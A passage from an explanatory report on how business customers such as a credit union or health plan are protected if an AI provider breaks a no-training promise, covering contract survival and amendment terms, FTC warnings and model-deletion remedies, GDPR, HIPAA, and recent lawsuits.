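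The duty to delete customer content within 30 days does survive, but OpenAI may keep content that broke its rules if reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people. OpenAI could therefore still hold a former customer's flagged conversations after both promises have ended. The data processing addendum would still restrict its use of any personal data in them. A sentence in the order form stating that the no-training and confidentiality clauses survive would settle the question.

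The list also omits the arbitration section. A former customer could argue that it can now go to court, but this probably wouldn't work for a dispute about events during the contract, because courts usually presume that an arbitration agreement covers those.

### How the terms can change

OpenAI can update its agreement by posting a new version on its website. It gives at least 30 days' notice if it decides, "in its sole judgment", that the change materially affects the customer, unless the law requires a faster change. A customer that keeps using the service after the change takes effect has accepted it. If the credit union's chatbot keeps answering members overnight, that counts as continued use, even if nobody at the credit union has read the notice.

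A customer that objects can stop using the service, but the termination section lets it end the contract only for a material breach or insolvency. If the credit union has committed to spend $60,000 this year, it may have to pay even if it switches the chatbot off.

An order form signed by both sides gives better protection, because updates OpenAI announces after the signing don't apply to it unless the law requires them. An automated order page doesn't count. If the credit union signs a one-year order form in January and OpenAI weakens its no-training clause in June, the old clause should apply until renewal. But an update related to a feature launched after the signing takes effect when the customer first uses that feature. An employee who tries a new voice tool in July might accept new data terms for that tool without knowing it.

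Changes to Anthropic's standard terms take effect 30 days after Anthropic posts them or gives notice, or immediately if it makes them in response to a change in the law. The terms don't exempt signed order forms, but changes "will not apply retroactively", which should protect conversations a customer sent before the change. OpenAI's agreement exempts existing disputes and signed order forms from changes, but has no general rule for content OpenAI already holds.

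### What the Federal Trade Commission can do

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices even if a contract caps the provider's liability or requires arbitration. In a January 2024 post, it warned companies that sell access to AI models that "there is no AI exemption from the laws on the books" (quoted in MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises*). The warning covered promises in marketing as well as in terms of service. This helps a customer that relied on a provider's privacy page, which may not be part of the contract.

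According to Inside Privacy's *FTC on Models as a Service*, the FTC said it could also act when a company leaves out important facts about its use of data, or uses data in ways that harm competition. A footnote in the FTC post mentions small businesses and enterprise users as well as consumers, so the warning isn't limited to personal accounts.

In a second post, on 13 February 2024, the FTC warned companies against loosening their data practices and telling people only through a retroactive change to the terms, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Says Unilateral Policy Changes for AI Product Development Could Be Unfair* (2024). In one of the cases behind the warning, described in Security Boulevard's *FTC Warns AI Companies About Changing Policies to Leverage User Data* (2024), the FTC in 2023 accused the genetic testing company 1Health of widening the range of third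 parties with whom it could share personal data, without notifying customers or getting their consent.

Posts like these explain how the agency reads the law, but they don't create rules. A credit union can complain to the FTC but can't sue under the FTC's statute, and it is unlikely to get compensation. The agency's priorities have also changed since 2024. In December 2025 it cancelled its order against Rytr, an AI writing service, partly because it thought the order burdened AI innovation. That case was about fake reviews, so it's weak evidence of how the agency would treat a broken no-training promise.

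The FTC's most drastic remedy is to make a company delete a model. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, a photo app it had accused of misleading users about facial recognition and keeping photos after people closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete the photos and the models it had built with them. In 2022 the company formerly called Weight Watchers agreed to destroy algorithms built on data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without proper parental consent.

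Both orders came from settlements, so no judge decided whether the FTC could have imposed them on a company that contested them. The models were also small compared with a leading language model, which may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars and may serve millions of people. If one credit union's conversations made up a tiny part of the training data, the FTC would more likely demand that the provider delete the stored conversations and leave them out of future models than demand that it delete the model. The FTC appears never to have ordered the deletion of a large language model.

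### Data processors under European law

An Irish credit union would have stronger legal backing. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data is the controller, and its processor may act only on its documented instructions. OpenAI accepts the role of processor in its data processing addendum.

A processor that trains on the data for its own purposes becomes a controller for that training. It then needs its own legal basis, which would be hard to find after it promised not to train. Regulators can fine a company that uses personal data without a legal basis up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Members can also claim compensation from the provider, including for distress, and the liability cap in the credit union's contract doesn't limit their claims.

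European regulators may also be able to order a company to erase unlawfully processed data or, in some cases, the model itself, according to a December 2024 opinion from the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national regulators together.

OpenAI's addendum lets a customer inspect its handling of personal data once a year, to the extent data protection law requires. The customer pays, and the results are OpenAI's confidential information. Where the law permits, OpenAI can provide a summary of its audit reports instead. For British data, the addendum incorporates standard clauses, many of which members can enforce themselves because the data is about them, a right the main agreement denies them.

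American customers get less from the addendum. Where California's privacy law applies, OpenAI promises not to combine a customer's personal data with data from other sources except as that law allows. Pooling the data in a training set could break this promise. If a complaint can't be resolved, OpenAI must stop processing the affected data when the customer tells it to in writing. But California's law exempts much of the financial and health information that federal rules already cover, so a credit union or health plan may not be able to rely on it.

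### Health data

A health plan must sign OpenAI's healthcare addendum before it sends OpenAI patients' information. Sending the information without the addendum would break OpenAI's agreement and probably HIPAA, which would weaken any complaint the plan made about training.

Under the right contract, the provider answers directly to the US health department for any use of the information that HIPAA forbids. HIPAA also presumes that a forbidden use is a breach unless the provider can show a low probability that the information was compromised. A provider that discovered it had trained on patients' records would therefore normally have to tell the health plan within 60 days. This duty is broader than the one in OpenAI's data processing addendum, which applies only to security failures. Patients can't sue under HIPAA itself, but state attorneys general can sue on their behalf.

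The National Credit Union Administration, which regulates credit unions, can't examine their technology vendors directly because its temporary power to do so expired at the end of 2001. It can only press credit unions to manage their vendors properly.

### Lawsuits in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025, a paying LinkedIn subscriber sued the company, alleging that it had shared customers' private messages with others to train AI. He dropped the case about nine days later, after LinkedIn showed his lawyers evidence that it had not used the messages this way. The court never ruled, but the subscriber got an answer faster than any of the technical tests could have provided one.

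In *Ambriz v. Google*, people who phoned companies such as Verizon and Hulu allege that Google violated California's wiretapping law by using its AI system for call centres to listen to their calls without their consent. In February 2025 the judge refused Google's request to dismiss the case, reasoning that the callers only had to allege that Google could use the calls for its own purposes, such as training, whether or not it did. Other judges have required plaintiffs to allege actual use.

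If the *Ambriz* reasoning prevails, people could sue a provider without proving that it trained on anything. The law allows $5,000 per violation, so twelve callers could claim as much as the credit union's entire $60,000 cap. A provider's best defence might be to make itself technically unable to use the data, since a promise not to use it wouldn't be enough.

The claims against Figma are the closest to a dispute over a software customer's content, but the judge sent them to arbitration without deciding them. No court appears to have ruled on whether an AI provider broke a no-training term in a business contract. An arbitrator may already have ruled on this, but arbitration is usually private, so other customers might never hear about it.
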